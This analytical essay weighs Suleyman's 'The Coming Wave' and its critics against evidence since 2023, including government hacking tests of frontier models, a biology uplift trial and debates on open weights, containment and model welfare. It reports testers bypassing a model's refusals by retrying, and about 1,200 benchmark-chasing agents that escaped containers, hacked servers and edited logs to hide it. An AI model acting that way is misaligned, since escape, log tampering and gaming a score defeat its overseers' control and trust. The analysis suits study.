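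Sympathetic reviewers drew different conclusions about what matters most, which supports McCluskey's point about priorities. Kirkus Reviews sees a culture of caution among AI developers as the key step. Publishers Weekly describes Suleyman as arguing that regulation is the key, although he insists that regulation alone is not enough.

McCluskey also doubts several of the individual measures. Suleyman wants to limit the copying of AI weights, but McCluskey asks how anyone could reliably stop an AI from copying its own. A culture of openness modelled on air safety depends on failures becoming serious gradually enough for people to learn from them. An airline can study one crash to prevent the next, but people might not get a second chance after a sufficiently bad AI failure. McCluskey judges the advice "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for what is coming. He also tells readers that nearly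 all of the book's value is in its first third or half and that they can stop partway through, before they reach "Life After the Anthropocene".

In a review for the journal *Æther*, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force argues that Suleyman overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology, concentrates on the worst cases and neglects the chance that societies will adapt to the technologies gradually. Diplomatic Courier's reviewer, by contrast, finds that Suleyman generally balances promise and peril. Worley also considers most or all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need, and he says that Suleyman admits they are unrealistic.

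Suleyman's best answer to Worley is that a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a lot of expense and paperwork. He also doesn't quite make the admission that Worley attributes to him, since he calls containment impossible only in the world as it is. Worley himself describes a modest measure that was already working, the guardrails developers put on a model's output. In February 2024 he asked Google's Gemini whether it agreed with the book, and he took its noncommittal reply as an example of these guardrails.

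McCluskey and Worley can't both be right about the danger, but they could both be right about the steps, because a treaty might be almost impossible to negotiate and still fail to stop an AI that copies itself. Timing doesn't fully explain their disagreement about the danger. McCluskey finds the remedies too mild even though he guesses that human-level AI will arrive in the early 2030s, later than Suleyman's forecast of about 2026 for a very wide range of tasks. He worries about AI that improves or copies itself, whereas Worley writes that the wave as Suleyman describes it "may or may not come to pass". A government would probably drop the most expensive steps if it agreed with Worley, but would have to look for stronger ones if it agreed with McCluskey.

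## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2023

Suleyman and his critics disagree about four things that events can test: how large the danger is, whether anyone can slow the spread of these technologies, whether companies and states will accept binding limits, and whether people can stay in charge of systems more capable than they are.

### How large the danger is

Worley thought the wave might never arrive in the form Suleyman describes. In Chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar had predicted that AI would match people at a great many tasks by about 2026. This is a weaker forecast than one of "artificial general intelligence", which their glossary defines as AI that outdoes the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. It is much closer to "artificial capable intelligence", an earlier stage in which AI can achieve a wide range of complex tasks but is still far from fully general.

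On that reading, the forecast was about right. Suleyman (2025) reports in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a notoriously hard series of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solve about 20 per cent at best. Progress in hacking matters more to the book's argument, because AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the disasters Suleyman lists.

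The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, has AI models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

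The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the slightly earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated Hard, and none of those rated Elite, on real software and hardware. Even so, Suleyman worries about what a small group can do cheaply, and $168 is very little for an intrusion into a hardened network. The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

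The evidence on biology is much less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

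The group with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. More of them also grew cells successfully, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn practical laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. This could explain why the results for hacking and biology differ so much, since a model can carry out a cyberattack itself but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

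The trial makes the professor's warning about DNA synthesisers less frightening, since most of these novices failed even though they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The models used are now more than a year old. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

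A larger trial with current models would settle much of this. By a rough calculation, it would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. For hacking, the most useful test would put a working security team on the network and leave the model's safeguards on. Neither test could completely refute Suleyman, because his argument requires only a slim chance of disaster. If all 300 people with AI failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would be worrying if thousands of people tried.

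### Whether anyone can slow the spread

Suleyman expects powerful technologies to spread but thinks governments and developers can slow them down. McCluskey doubts that anyone could reliably stop AI models from being copied, and Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any authority could police dangerous development worldwide. In many cases no one has to steal a model, because the developer publishes its weights.

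The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking in July 2026. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer attacks, it matched one from November 2025.

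The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model permanently gives up these powers. Some open models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Nobody can shut down a model once copies are on private computers, so containment in the glossary's strongest sense is already impossible for these systems.

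A weaker kind of containment that gives defenders more time is still possible. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one about as good at hacking would appear between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that the past gap doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability, so this estimate is only a guess. But it suggests that companies may have only a few months to repair their networks. The narrowing gap doesn't prove that American chip controls failed, since it might have been narrower still without them.

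Price matters as well as timing. At advertised prices, a full-length attack run on one of the institute's test networks cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network as the others, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The date when an open-weight model first breaks into Zero Energy will be good evidence of how long the delay is. Suleyman's hope of slowing the spread will look reasonable if that takes several years, but governments will have to rely mostly on defence if it takes a few months. It would also help to know whether developers can keep dangerous skills out of an open model during training, and whether outsiders could then cheaply teach it those skills.

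### Whether companies and states can bind themselves

Suleyman's programme depends on companies giving up some profit for safety and on rival states accepting common rules. Worley considers most of its steps unattainable, and Bello expects profit to keep determining what the large companies do.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is a limit the company set for itself and can change. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a forthcoming Astra model had reached the threshold, it stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls. Constantin reports that OpenAI then gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating when it launched the model in November 2026. The threshold led to more precautions but didn't stop the release.

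A contract can bind a company more tightly. According to Fortune (2025), a deal with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and had capped the computing it could use to train a model. The cap was a number both sides could check, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to care whether Microsoft kept to it. A treaty on AI would need both features. Suleyman, though, called the cap "a big limitation", and once Microsoft was free of it, he announced a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that performs far beyond human level. His objection shows how unwelcome limits are to a company bound by them, even when the person in charge has written a book in favour of containment, though it doesn't make limits a bad idea.

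Governments have begun outside audits. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design of the test network. This is close to what Suleyman wanted from auditors. But an audit only produces information, and the institute published its results about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. His programme would also need a regulator that could refuse permission and a treaty to apply the same rule abroad.

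These examples are few, but they fit the sceptics' expectations better than Suleyman's hopes. The sceptics would have to reconsider if a regulator blocked a profitable model against its developer's wishes and the decision held. The test for international limits is harder. The United States and China would both have to give up a capability they wanted and let inspectors verify that they had done so.

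### Whether people can stay in charge

In 2023 Suleyman was fairly hopeful about the engineering side of control, while McCluskey thought the book's remedies too ordinary for AI that might improve or copy itself. Suleyman has since moved towards McCluskey's view. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he asks how anyone could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer".

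In response, Suleyman proposes building "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would mostly specialise in problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and would have limited autonomy. He argues that a set of specialised systems would be easier to contain than one designed to outperform humans at everything.

This describes the kind of AI people would live with, which the 2023 vision barely covered. It also eases one of the tensions in the closing section, because Suleyman now wants AI companions to support human relationships rather than replace them. But a companion for everyone that helps people learn, work and feel supported is hardly a narrow system. The democratic part of the vision has also become weaker. Suleyman welcomes oversight and a discussion of laws and norms, and he asks who should judge whether companies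 are building AI for humanity's benefit, but he doesn't answer. He writes instead that this is "the superintelligence I believe the world wants", which is one executive's belief about public opinion and no substitute for a public decision.

Keeping humans in control may also slow AI development. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster, so a careful company could fall behind careless ones. His design can't prevent that unless rivals adopt it too.

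In the book, Suleyman treated debates about consciousness as a distraction, but by September 2026 he had a more specific concern. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that developers must not train AIs to think that they might be conscious. He mainly criticizes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses to train the model. He objects that Anthropic teaches Claude to be uncertain about its moral status and then treats that uncertainty as a sign that Claude may have moral status. He also thinks that consciousness probably requires a living body. Above all, he fears that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports his warning about AI with its own objectives and resources.

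Anthropic's position is more cautious than Suleyman's. In a passage that he quotes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the company is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and that the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". If there is a real chance that an AI can suffer, ignoring it could be a serious wrong, and a precaution such as interviewing a model before retiring it takes little effort. Suleyman admits that the science of consciousness isn't settled, so his flat statement that AIs are not conscious goes further than his evidence. He is right that Claude's expressions of uncertainty prove nothing, since Anthropic trained Claude on a text that expresses the same uncertainty. For the same reason, denials from a model that had learned to deny being conscious would prove nothing either.

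People can care about a model's welfare without giving up control of it. To help find out whether the two aims conflict in practice, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about their own moral status, then compare how often each resists being shut down or hides what it is doing. A clear difference would support Suleyman, while similar results would suggest that he is worrying about the wrong part of training.

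His own best example points to a different cause, because the pursuit of a test score was enough to make AI agents break out of containment. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be sealed in its own container, had the goal of getting the highest possible score on a benchmark. The agents built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to cover their tracks. They hacked into OpenAI's own servers and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a literal failure of containment, and it strongly supports the book's general warning. But Suleyman doesn't claim that these agents thought they were conscious. He asks readers to imagine how much worse things would have been if they had.

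Suleyman took up the question of understanding two months later, in a conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for a Microsoft magazine. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) describes it as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. In his 2023 vision, Suleyman takes that understanding for granted. Harari described how this might go wrong in a separate interview with the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, covered in El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He said that AIs will take control of the financial system and that people will stop trusting one another. Voters in that world could keep the legal right to set terms for AI and still be unable to use that right well.

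Specialists would also have to check that the machines are under control. The best evidence would come from a model clearly capable of catastrophic harm. Outside reviewers with full access would need to judge its risk to be low and trace that to its safeguards rather than to gaps in its abilities.
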